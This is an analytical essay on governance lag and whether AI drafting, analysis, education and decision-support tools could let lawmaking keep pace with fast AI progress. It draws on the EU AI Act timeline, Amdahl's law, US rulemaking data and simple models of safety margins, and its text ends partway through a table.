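# Whether AI Tools Can Speed Up Slow Governance and Social Adaptation

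## Why governance lags technology, and what AI tools might change

Governance lag is the time between a technology creating a need for rules and working rules taking effect. The European Union's AI Act, which sets obligations for AI systems according to the risks they pose, shows how long that can be. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, the final text appeared in July 2024, and the last rules for high-risk systems will apply in August 2028. ChatGPT did not exist when the Commission made its proposal, which covered only systems built for specific purposes, so legislators later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models.

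Adaptation is broader than rulemaking. It includes the changes in skills, organisations and institutions that let a society live safely with a new capability. A school does not need a new statute to redesign its exams for students who have chatbots, nor does a hospital need one to train nurses to check automated diagnoses.

AI is unusual because it creates a need for new rules and can also help make them. Language models can draft legal text, summarise evidence, teach, and help officials decide cases. Some people conclude that rapid AI progress need not leave society further behind, because governance would speed up too. Whether that is plausible depends a good deal on why governance is slow.

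### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Larry Downes, a lawyer turned business consultant and journalist, gave it its best-known wording. *Larry Downes, The Laws of Disruption* (Selby, 2010), a review of his 2009 book, traces the idea to a business bestseller that Downes co-wrote in 1998. The blog essay *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his later version: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Downes favoured free markets and distrusted regulators, so he thought it was mostly good that law trailed behind innovation.

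Downes (2008), in *Dog Bites Man*, also argues that the law is slow by design. Judges apply old precedents to new facts, and legislatures deliberate to curb passion and overreaction. This works while society changes gradually, but when a technology changes things quickly, the results become erratic. When he wrote, courts in the United States and France had just reached opposite conclusions, on nearly identical facts, about eBay's liability for goods sold on its site.

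Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, treated the gap as something to fix. In his chapter of Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, he describes exponential trends in computing power, DNA sequencing and brain scanning. He argues that legislatures, agencies and courts have meanwhile become slower in recent decades, and that they often write rules as if circumstances will not change. His example is an American air-quality law in which Congress tied a set of obligations to the existing ozone standard, even though the same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise that standard periodically. Once the agency revised it, the obligations no longer made sense.

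Exponential technical progress does not imply an equally fast-growing need for new rules. Doubling transistor counts does not double that need, and many technical improvements raise no new legal questions. The argument's claim about institutions matters more for AI tools. Marchant's remedies include expedited rulemaking (rulemaking is the procedure by which an agency turns a statute into detailed binding regulations), clauses that make a law expire unless legislators renew it, compulsory periodic reviews, specialised courts, and broad principles in place of detailed prescriptions. These all change legal procedure or institutions. In 2011 he had little reason to consider using machines to do the drafting.

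Discussions of the pacing problem usually also cite the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a new technology, and some of them acquire an interest in keeping it as it is. They then resist control just when experience has shown what kind would be desirable.

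The pacing problem concerns speed, whereas the early half of Collingridge's dilemma concerns information. A legislature that could write a bill overnight would still not know the effects of a product that nobody has used yet. The 2018 blog essay therefore seems too quick to call the dilemma little more than a restatement of the pacing problem, with a hint that governments should step in early. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the bind created by this lack of information as a choice between "reckless action" without sufficient facts and "paralysis". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the current version an "evidence dilemma". It notes that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their models, and that it is too early to judge in detail how recent laws in the EU, South Korea and California will affect actual risks.

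Neither idea proves that law must always lag behind technology. The same blog essay warns against treating technology as a force outside society's control, and cites the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that modern transport and communications greatly helped governments to grow in the twentieth century. That is a precedent for technology increasing the state's size and reach, but a bigger government does not necessarily act faster.

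### Three causes of lag

Governance can be slow because nobody has yet done the necessary thinking and writing, because people disagree about the available options, or because a certain amount of time must pass after everyone has agreed. The AI Act provides an example of each.

Unfinished work is one source of delay. The Act leaves much technical detail to harmonised standards, which spell out how to meet legal requirements. A company that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. According to the European Parliament briefing, one standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the rest were still in development. Legislators had by then postponed the high-risk rules,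 partly because the standards weren't ready.

Disagreement can also slow governance. Tekla Emborg's post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), describes the final weeks of negotiation over the AI Act, when the Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states) and the Commission fought over whether to include the most capable general-purpose models. Companies lobbied to keep such models out. The difficulty was that the parties wanted different things, which a better-written clause would not have changed.

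The length of calendar-time processes depends on dates, waiting periods or human life, and hardly at all on how much thinking there is to do. The Act's text was final in July 2024, but its bans on certain practices applied only from February 2025, its chapter on general-purpose models from August 2025 and most of the rest from August 2026. Notice periods, elections and much of training work the same way. Trial and error does too, because a regulator cannot learn from a rule's second year until that year has happened.

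Real delays usually have more than one of these causes. The standards are late partly because the experts on a standards committee have to agree on the text as well as write it. One cause can also lead to another. Missing documents led legislators to set new dates in 2027 and 2028, and those dates now bind companies and authorities however quickly anyone finishes writing.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), which covers robots and other machines that run on AI, divides lag by stage instead of by cause: the delay before governments can see what is happening, the delay before institutions respond, and the delay before help reaches the people who lose out. Liu's warehouse example shows why the first delay can be long. Robots take over moving goods around the building while the workers go on picking and packing. Everyone still has a job, so employment statistics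 don't reflect the change in the work or in the demand for it. Liu's stages help locate a delay, but sorting by cause is more useful for asking whether software could shorten it.

### Four kinds of tool

Drafting tools produce and check legal text, such as bills, amendments, regulations and technical standards. They apply most directly to unfinished work. They could also help negotiators a little by turning a half-formed compromise into precise wording while the parties are still in the room.

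Policy analysis tools gather evidence, compare options, estimate effects and sort the replies to public consultations. Much of this is unfinished work too, but the tools could also ease the information side of Collingridge's dilemma by helping governments notice effects sooner. In the warehouse case, someone would first have to collect data about tasks as well as jobs. Better evidence may reduce disagreement over a forecast, but it probably won't persuade a company that expects to lose money under a rule.

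Education tools, which include tutoring systems for students and training for teachers, workers and officials, have the clearest potential to save calendar time. Liu observes that companies can change their workflows quickly but retraining is much slower, so a tool that cut the hours needed to learn a skill would matter. People would still need months of practice after the lessons, and employers would still have to release staff to take them.

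Decision-support tools help officials apply existing rules, for instance by summarising case files, ranking applications by urgency or suggesting which companies to inspect. Although officials use these tools only after a law has passed, they can still affect governance lag, because the lag is defined as lasting until there are working rules. A rule does not work very well when its enforcers face a two-year backlog of cases they have not had time to decide.

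Moving an election or abolishing a waiting period requires people to change the procedure, which none of these tools can do for them. Emborg, for example, discusses letting the Commission amend the list of high-risk uses on its own, without the full legislative process. That would save time that no drafting assistant can save. It would also reduce democratic input somewhat, although the Parliament and the Council could still object.

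### What experts expect

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, December 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether specialists think regulation will keep up. The researchers ran a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that sets out the range of expert opinion on a policy question, whereas an ordinary Delphi study pushes a panel towards consensus. They invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round, in April and May 2024, and nineteen answered the second. Twelve people answered both, so 29 experts took part in all.

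Experts were asked whether AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps. Of the respondents, 45% thought this likely, 36% thought it very likely, and 18% chose the middle of the scale. Nobody thought it unlikely, and 86% considered it undesirable or very undesirable. While 86% wanted robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade, only 28% expected it.

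The written comments show more disagreement than the numbers. One expert remarked that the AI Act took years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed and premature, which is an example of the Collingridge dilemma. Another argued that regulation does not always lag behind innovation, and that the claim that it does is an old one. This expert said that laws such as the AI Act and the EU's data protection regulation avoid naming particular technologies, and that their purpose is to state values that new products must meet.

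In the second round, the panel rated what would keep the AI Act up to date. Enough resources for the authorities that enforce it ranked first, with 84% calling this somewhat or very important, followed by amending the Act through secondary legislation at 78%. A technology-neutral definition of AI reached 61%, and regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings in which companies test products before they must fully comply) came last at 50%. If the panel is right, decision support in understaffed agencies deserves at least as much attention as faster drafting of new statutes. Drafting tools still have a role, because updating secondary rules is partly a writing job.

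These are the opinions of a small group. About one in nine of the people invited answered the first round, only two of those worked in industry, and everyone was thinking about Europe. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this mix may have given the panel more faith in formal regulation than a different panel would have had. AI has also advanced for more than two years since they answered. The 81% who expected governments to fall behind were not judging whether AI tools could help them catch up, because the forecasting question did not ask them to suppose that governments would use AI heavily themselves. The panel came closest to considering such use in an open question about AI's benefits for democracy, where the largest benefit to emerge was better informed and more deliberative decision-making.

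### What nobody has measured well

Published figures for how fast institutions change are mostly guesses, which makes it hard to compare institutional adaptation with AI progress. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which models institutions that hand decisions to advanced AI, assumes that they lose 8% of their capacity a year. Its supporting figures come from other settings: a loss of 10–15% each time someone new takes over a significant role, a decline of 10–12% in the US Defense Department's in-house technical capability, and a gap between humans and AI that widens by 12–15% a year in teams whose members have no discretion. All of these exceed 8%, one is not an annual rate, and none comes from a government that delegated its decisions to AI. The 8% figure also describes erosion, not adaptation. Still, anyone who needed an adaptation rate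 for a model would have to reason by similar analogies.

Liu's more practical approach is to time three intervals: from a change in deployment to reliable data about it, from a verified signal to a substantive response, and from measurable harm to the arrival of support. He counts opening a formal regulatory review as a substantive response, but not public statements or preliminary consultations. This is a more lenient test than requiring working rules to be in force. He would also record how much of a sector the data cover, since a government can respond promptly to the deployments it sees and miss most of the others.

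Even good measurements of how long governance lags technology would not show how much governance is enough. There is no agreed measure of adequacy, and most public trackers count laws and strategies, which is weak evidence of whether harm has fallen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all developed effective safety institutions. It treats this as evidence that improvement is possible, but does not assume that improvement will come in time or be sufficient in a given case. It also points out that if safeguards are inadequate at the start, improving them at the same pace as the technology does not make them adequate.

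## Uniform and uneven speedup

The claim that governance will speed up along with AI is easier to check as a numbered argument:

1. Faster AI progress does harm because governance falls further behind.
2. AI speeds up the work that governance consists of, such as drafting, analysis, teaching and deciding cases.
3. Institutions adopt the new tools about as fast as capabilities advance.
4. So the gap between capabilities and governance need not widen.

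Premise 1 depends on what the slow parts of governance are for. If negotiation, public consent and waiting periods protect people in their own right, a government could close the gap by cutting them and still do harm. Trials of AI tools in parliaments, agencies and research services bear on premise 2, as does how much of the time saved on one step carries over to the whole procedure. The evidence on premise 3 is how widely officials, teachers and students use AI, and how far they trail companies. People who want to build governance tools ahead of other capabilities are trying to make premises 2 and 3 true, while those who would rather slow capabilities down tend to doubt that those premises will become true in time.

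Someone can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because premise 2 leaves the size of the speedup unspecified. A tool speeds up governance whether it cuts the time needed to pass a law by a tenth or by nine-tenths, but only the larger cut could let governance keep up with AI that was advancing several times faster than before.

### A century in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) clearly explains why governance might not keep up. William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI systems do so much of the world's research that technology advances far faster than ever before.

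To convey how that might feel, they compress the discoveries, inventions and political movements of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925, and people walk on the Moon by the middle of 1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later.

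If events moved ten times faster, the thirteen-day Cuban Missile Crisis would be over in 31 hours. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations and believed that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's view of something that didn't happen, but he was in a good position to judge how much the extra days had mattered.

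None of this would be a problem in a uniform speedup, where every relevant process goes faster by the same factor. Kennedy would think and talk ten times as fast, so his 20 minutes would feel like more than three hours to him. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that in such a world the same events would happen, only sooner. In a 2025 interview, *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*, MacAskill adds that it is a philosophical question whether speeding up literally everything would make any meaningful difference. The compressed century is alarming because readers imagine living through it at their normal speed.

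An uneven speedup is also more realistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse call it asymmetric acceleration when some processes speed up and others don't. Human thought, conversation and learning are hard to accelerate, and many institutions run on rigid schedules. When technology speeds up and a process keeps its old pace, the effect is the same as if that process had slowed down. They therefore offer a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology changes as it did between 1925 and 2025, but everyone is awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day, about a tenth of a normal waking day. People would have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act on it quickly.

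MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of a rigid schedule comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced the final trial results. One possible reason is that the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 calendar days ahead. Analysing the trial data faster would not have shortened that notice period. But 15 days would account for only about half of the wait, so the rest could perhaps have been shortened.

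The image of people awake for 100 minutes a day leaves out the help from AI tools that the optimistic argument relies on. These tools are like a staff that works through the other 22 hours and has a briefing ready when a minister wakes up. With such a staff, she would get through much more than a tenth of her former work. She would still have to read the briefing, decide whether to trust it, and reach agreement with colleagues who are also awake for only 100 minutes. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly think that superintelligent advisers might help significantly, but that the speed of human brains and institutional schedules would still limit good decision-making.

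They also believe that the compressed century is close to a forecast, because they think AI will probably drive a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. In early 2025, they estimated that the research effort AI systems could supply was on course to grow about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability was getting about ten times cheaper each year and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Once AI's contribution rivalled the human one, total research effort would start to grow at closer to the AI rate.

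More research effort produces results faster in some fields than in others, so technology would speed up unevenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, and smaller gains in drug development and particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments. This matters for governance because the rules for each technology have to keep pace with that technology, not with the average pace of research.

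MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that the fast decade would be worse than the slow century. Some unevenness is good. Ageing and disease don't speed up when research does, so a cure that comes sooner reaches people who would otherwise have died waiting. Such deaths are central to Nick Bostrom's argument in a 2026 working paper, described in Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*.

They also reply to a more ambitious version of the argument, that society can leave most problems to superintelligent AI if the AI reliably does what people intend. They partly agree. If AI will soon search for drug candidates far better than people can, paying for a larger manual search today has limited value. But some problems will arrive before the AI that could help with them. Others have long lead times, because new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate and terms of political office last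 years. People who will make important decisions also need to learn the background beforehand, since their knowledge and beliefs may not adapt quickly enough once events are under way.

### How much progress passes while a law is made

A simple ratio shows what it would take for governance to keep up. Suppose that a process, such as making a law and putting it into force, takes L years at the old pace. Capabilities now advance c times faster than before, and governance runs g times faster. The process then takes L/g calendar years. Each of those years contains as much AI progress as c years used to, so the amount of progress that passes before the law takes effect, measured in years at the old pace, is

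c·L/g.

The results below are for a process that used to take three years, when capabilities advance three times faster than before.

| Governance speedup (g) | Calendar years needed | Old-pace years of AI progress meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 3 | 9 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The amount of AI progress stays at three years only if g equals c, the uniform case. With g at 1.2, the legislature finishes six months sooner than it used to, but 7.5 years' worth of AI progress at the old pace now occurs while it works. A government could therefore accurately report that AI had made it faster and still be further behind the technology than before. For a law that takes seven years without the speedup, roughly as long as the AI Act will take, the same values of c and g would let 17.5 old-pace years of progress pass.

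Exponential growth alone does not make c large. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the computing power used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. If that rate continues, c for computing power is exactly 1, because each year brings the same proportional advance as the year before. A c of 3 would mean three such advances in one year, or growth of about 91-fold. Premise 3 is therefore much more demanding if AI starts to accelerate its own development than if it continues on its current trend.

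The factor g is just as easy to overstate. It applies to the total time from recognising a problem to a rule taking effect. Software that triples the speed of drafting makes g equal to 3 only if drafting is the entire process.

The ratio also treats c as independent of g, which may be too pessimistic. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that if only some areas of progress moved ahead, the areas left behind might hold back the others. If companies could not deploy new systems until a regulator approved them, a slow regulator would lower c towards g and partly close the gap. This seems plausible for medical devices and self-driving cars, but much less so for a model that a company trains and uses internally without needing approval.

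### A higher rate and an earlier date

"Faster AI" can mean that AI advances at a higher rate from now on, which Ord calls a speed-up. It can also mean that AI gets a one-off push and then continues at its old rate, so that everything arrives some months earlier, which he calls an advancement. The ratio covers speed-ups. A laboratory that publishes a useful training method six months before anyone else would have found it causes an advancement. When Ord introduced *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he remarked that people who talk about speed-ups often conflate the two and mostly have advancements in mind.

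Ord's analysis shows that even uniform advancement can do harm. Suppose that science, the economy, institutions and moral norms all moved ahead by a year together. If humanity ends at a fixed date, for example through a natural event, people exchange a year at today's quality of life for an extra year at the final, presumably higher one. But if something humanity invents causes the end, the invention also arrives a year earlier, and humanity loses a year of life. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer. He does not say which kind of ending is more likely. The second case still counts against premise 1, because earlier progress does harm even though governance has not fallen behind.

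In a comment on the same work, Ord grants that there is a plausible case that advancing AI "roughly advances everything". If so, AI arriving early would leave governance about where it was relative to the technology. An important exception is the work officials do before AI tools arrive. If the tools arrive six months early, officials will have had six months less for meetings, hearings and ordinary human drafting.

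A small model shows how much this matters. It is this text's own, and it is deliberately simple. Suppose that officials have W months of work left on a protective rule, at their ordinary pace. AI tools arrive in month A, after which the work goes g times faster. The dangerous capability that the rule is meant for arrives in month T. When the tools come, W − A months of work remain, and with the tools they take (W − A)/g months. The rule is therefore ready in month A + (W − A)/g. The safety margin, which is the time by which the rule precedes the capability, is

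T − A − (W − A)/g.

Suppose all AI, both the tools and the dangerous capability, arrives D months earlier. The interval between them, T − A, stays the same. But officials have had D fewer months of ordinary work by the time the tools come, so D more months' worth of work remain, which take D/g months to finish with the tools. The safety margin therefore shrinks by D/g months. The rule is still ready D − D/g, or D(1 − 1/g), months sooner than before, because the tools come D months earlier and the extra work takes only D/g months.

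With D at 6 and g at 1.25, governance finishes 1.2 months sooner and the margin shrinks by 4.8 months. Suppose, for example, that 30 months of work remain, the tools are due in month 12 and the capability in month 36. The rule is ready in month 26.4, which leaves a margin of 9.6 months. If both the tools and the capability arrive six months earlier, the rule is ready in month 25.2, but the capability arrives in month 30, so the margin is halved to 4.8 months.

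Faster tools reduce the loss but never turn it into a gain. The margin loses three months at g = 2 and a little over half a month at g = 10. The loss comes from the ordinary work that people would have done before the tools existed. The faster the tools, the less that work would have been worth. MacAskill and Moorhouse see little point in a larger manual search for drugs today for the same reason.

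These results assume that g is constant, that institutions adopt the tools immediately, and that the work is unfinished when the tools arrive. The first assumption matters little. If the tools keep improving, the loss depends on how fast they are by the end, when officials are finishing the extra D months' worth of work, so it is smaller than an early value of g would suggest.

Slow adoption is more serious, and its effect depends on its cause. If an agency always adopts a new tool a year after its release, releasing the tool earlier makes adoption earlier by the same amount. The loss is still D/g, although the margin was smaller to begin with. If adoption has to wait for a particular budget round or procurement date, an earlier release doesn't make it happen sooner, and the margin loses all D months. The margin also loses all D months if officials finish the rule before any tools arrive.

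The model also assumes that work done before the tools arrive is useful. Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to doubt this, because early on nobody knows what effects a rule should prevent. If each early month produces only a fraction e of an ordinary month's work, the loss falls to e·D/g. If officials can do nothing until they have seen the technology (e = 0), their whole schedule moves with AI and the margin doesn't change. Estimates of the harm from an early arrival should therefore depend a good deal on how much useful work regulators could do now.

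### Christiano's break-even case

In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used a different argument to suggest that faster progress reduces safety less than it appears to. He was responding to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), in which Conjecture, an AI company concerned with alignment, argued that anyone who sees a substantial chance of catastrophe from AI should regard faster public progress as "obviously bad" and demand overwhelming evidence before making an exception.

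One of its targets was a passage in Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* about RLHF, a method of training models on human ratings of their answers. Christiano had warned that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, meaning abilities that AI systems could already have but people had not yet noticed. Progress would look slow for a while, then become more abrupt as people caught up. Similar ideas were already circulating. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists among the objections she had heard that speeding up now might force later progress to be slower, and that safety researchers do their best work just before a dangerous system exists.

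In the thread under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano guessed that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring later milestones forward by only half a year. Investment, chip production, training researchers and building products all take time of their own, and they speed up by less than a full year. Society therefore loses one year now and gets half a year back later, which breaks even if a later year is worth twice as much as a present one. More generally, the exchange breaks even when the fraction of a year regained, multiplied by the relative value of later years, equals one. If only a quarter of a year came back, later years would have to be four times as valuable.

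He thought later years were more valuable because investment in safety and other adaptation increases as a risk becomes more immediate. He estimated that most of the safety community's work at the time was worth a tenth or less of work done closer to a catastrophe. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which was added late, fits that pattern.

Christiano offered breaking even as an illustration. He actually thought that accelerating AI had probably switched from beneficial to harmful around the time of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. By 2023 he considered acceleration "probably net negative", though less so than people would think if they ignored the time regained. He said he might change his mind if really good safety work turned out to have needed systems on which people could study the risks directly.

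In a second comment in the thread, he guessed that accelerating capabilities by a month did about ten times as much harm as accelerating safety research by a month did good. Safety research was only one of the useful things going on, and faster capabilities left a month less for all of them. He expected the figure to rise as more of the world began to respond and adapt to AI. This fits with his first comment, because if time is valuable due to adaptation, a speedup does more harm when more adaptation is happening.

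Conjecture's reply dealt mainly with the half-year. Conjecture agreed that progress had become harmful, though it put the turning point nearer GPT-2. But it thought Christiano was treating the existing approach to AI as too inevitable. It argued that if early successes had not drawn attention to very large language models, the field could have gone in other directions, such as towards smaller, specialised systems. Holding back would then not have produced an overhang that later researchers quickly used up.

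Others in the thread disagreed about whether an early push grows, shrinks or stays the same size. Conjecture's original post argued that it grows, because progress compounds. Conjecture later gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows at 20% a year to more than $12 billion after ten years. One commenter answered that this misunderstands exponential growth. If capabilities grow in proportion to their current level, a push equal to one year's progress brings every later milestone forward by exactly one year, whenever the push happens. This is the assumption behind the margin model above, in which everything moves by the same D months, but Christiano's half-year requires the push to shrink.

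A commenter from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reported that the group had looked at past trends in AI and other technologies, and that large advances did not seem to affect the proportional rate of progress afterwards. That counts against Christiano's view, although the commenter still guessed that he was right. The dataset was small, nobody had done rigorous statistics on it, and most of the trends were close to exponential, so it provided little evidence about a field where easy gains were starting to run out. The commenter also doubted that people would use more time with visibly dangerous AI well, because greater awareness of AI risk had arguably led some people to push capabilities harder in the past.

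Regaining half a year when danger is close is also worth a lot only if the people who could use that time know they have it. *A note about differential technological development* responds to an imagined researcher who wants to advance capabilities now and promises to pause when danger is close. It argues that there probably won't be much time left by then, partly because several groups tend to make the same discovery at once, and partly because the field seems likely to publish most of its critical insights.

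In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting an intelligence explosion earlier could stretch it out and make its fastest period more manageable. If researchers found more of the available software improvements now, fewer would remain to be found all at once later. Like Christiano, MacAskill and Moorhouse would give up some early time in exchange for a slower and better-informed period near the end.

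In Christiano's account, later time is valuable because more people are paying attention, they are spending more on safety, and they have more relevant systems to study. This argument does not depend on AI tools, since all of that could be true even if no official ever used a language model. Tools could separately make every month of governance more productive, even if public attention never rose.

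The two arguments can be combined. Suppose, as Christiano guessed, that the push shrinks by half, so that governance tools arrive six months earlier but the dangerous capability only three months earlier. With g at 1.25, the rule is ready 1.2 months sooner, and the margin shrinks by 1.8 months instead of 4.8. With g at 2, the rule is ready three months sooner and the margin doesn't change. An early arrival of AI would leave more time to spare only if governance from end to end runs more than twice as fast and the later slowdown happens.

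## Why a faster step may not make a faster process

Governance can run twice as fast from end to end only if the steps that take most of the time speed up. A stage speedup is how many times faster one step becomes, and end-to-end time is the time from recognising a problem to a rule or practice taking effect. Suppose a parliamentary researcher preparing for a committee hearing uses AI to write a briefing in one day instead of ten. The stage speedup is ten, but the hearing may still take place on the date the committee had already chosen.

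Amdahl's law relates the two. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the underlying argument in 1967 about programs in which extra processors can speed up only some of the work:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

For a law or regulation, p is the share of the old end-to-end time spent on the step that the tool speeds up, s is the speedup of that step, and S is the speedup of the whole process. S is the same quantity as g in the earlier comparison of lawmaking with AI progress. The remaining share, 1 − p, is the time spent on everything the tool doesn't affect. Even if the step becomes instantaneous, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), so doubling the speed of the whole process requires tools that speed up steps that took up at least half of the old time.

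### How a US agency makes a rule

The process for making federal regulations in the United States is a good test because it is public and auditors have timed it. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reconstructed the timelines of 16 rules that agencies had issued between January 2006 and May 2008.

An agency first decides that it needs a rule, perhaps because Congress has ordered one or because its own staff have found a problem. Officials told GAO that this early work has no set length and is sometimes a major part of the process. Two of the 16 rules, both on drinking water, relied on an expert panel that met years before the Environmental Protection Agency proposed them. Lawyers, economists and specialists then draft the rule, along with a preamble giving the reasons for it and the analyses that statutes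 require, such as an analysis of the rule's likely effect on small businesses.

If the rule is costly or raises new issues, the agency sends the draft to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, generally gives OIRA 90 days to review it. The Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says* puts the typical formal review at 60 days, with some lasting 120 or longer. The agency then publishes the proposal and invites comments. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs rulemaking, sets no minimum comment period, but the executive order recommends at least 60 days in most cases.

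After answering the comments, the agency sends the final version through OIRA again and publishes it. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires a 30-day wait before the rule takes effect. The Congressional Review Act extends the wait to 60 days for major rules, mostly those with a yearly economic effect of $100 million or more. Opponents can then sue, and a court may suspend the rule or send it back to the agency.

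| Step | Legal or usual length |
|---|---|
| Research and planning | No general limit; sometimes years |
| Drafting the proposal and its analyses | No general limit |
| White House review of the proposal | Generally up to 90 days |
| Publishing the proposal | Usually days |
| Public comment | Usually 30 to 60 days |
| Answering comments and revising | No general limit |
| White House review of the final rule | Generally up to 90 days |
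| Publishing the final rule | Usually days |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | At least 30 days, or 60 for a major rule |
| Litigation | Months or years, if anyone sues |

GAO reported that rules took just over four years on average from initiation to publication of the final rule, with a range from about one year to nearly fourteen. In the text version of its chart, the totals for two rules do not match the sum of their periods. A rule on crash data recorders in cars has periods of 1.67 and 2.17 years but a listed total of 2.84. A rule on drug labels for physicians has periods of 8.83 and 5.08 years but a listed total of 5.91, which must be wrong because GAO elsewhere gives about 13 years for the same rule. Adding up the separate periods gives an average of 4.3 years, which is consistent with GAO's reported average.

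That average isn't very typical, though, because two Food and Drug Administration rules, on drug labels and dietary supplements, account for more than a third of all the time in the sample. The median is about 3.4 years. GAO also warned that its sample does not represent all agencies or all rules. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns for stronger regulation, found a shorter average. Safety+Health's *Public Citizen* puts it at 2.4 years for economically significant rules, although those finished in 2016 had taken 3.8. The two counts may measure from different starting points, since GAO relied on agencies' own estimates of when work began.

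About 62% of the time in GAO's sample came before the agency published its proposal. The agencies could not say how much of this was drafting, because none of them routinely tracked staff time by rule. For some of it, no one was working on the rule, since officials described setting rules aside while staff dealt with other things, such as a new order from Congress.

The White House's share is also uncertain. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) distinguishes three ways OIRA can cause delay: informal involvement before rulemaking begins, the extra work agencies do to prepare for its objections, and the formal review. Data exist only for the formal review. Any forecast about drafting tools therefore depends on a value of p for drafting that is largely a guess.

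### What instant drafting would save

If a rule takes 48 months, close to GAO's average, and drafting takes nine of them, then p is 9/48, or about 0.19. A tool that makes drafting three times faster cuts the total to 42 months, so the whole process is 1.14 times faster. If drafting is ten times faster, the total is 39.9 months. If drafting takes no time, the total is 39 months and S is 1.23.

Making drafting ten times faster therefore achieves almost all of the possible gain, and even a perfect drafting model would save less than a month more. If AI were meanwhile advancing three times faster than before, it would advance as much in those 39 months as it would have in almost ten years at the old pace. Before either speedup, AI advanced by four years' worth while the agency made the same rule.

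A 70% cut in total time, the figure the United Arab Emirates has announced for AI-assisted lawmaking, would shorten the 48-month process to 14.4 months, an overall speedup (S) of 3.3. If the faster steps took no time at all, they would need to have made up 70% of the old total, or about 34 months. If they became ten times faster, they would need to have made up 78%. A tool that only tripled the speed of each step could not reach the target even if it applied to every step, including the waiting.

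If the two White House reviews still take 90 days each and the public still has 60 days to comment, those steps take up about eight of the 14.4 months. The rest of the process, which used to take 40 months, would have to fit into the remaining 6.4, so it would have to go more than six times faster. That part includes managers' approvals and arguments between departments as well as writing.

AI could also speed up steps other than drafting. Suppose, again for illustration, that research and analysis take 12 months, drafting takes nine, and reading and answering comments takes six, and that all three become ten times faster. Their combined time falls from 27 months to 2.7, and the rule is ready in 23.7 months, about half the original time. That saves far more time than speeding up drafting alone could, but it is still well short of a 70% cut. It also assumes that agencies spend more than half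 of the original time on these three steps, and the agencies GAO reviewed had no records that could confirm this.

### The AI Act from proposal to application

Negotiation and planned transition periods take up most of the EU AI Act's timeline. The months below run from the Commission's proposal to the date when the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will apply.

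| Period | Months | Main reason for the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 to December 2023, from proposal to political deal | 32 | Agreement |
| December 2023 to July 2024, from deal to published law | 7 | Finishing the text, translation and formal votes |
| July 2024 to August 2026, the original transition | 25 | Dates set in the law |
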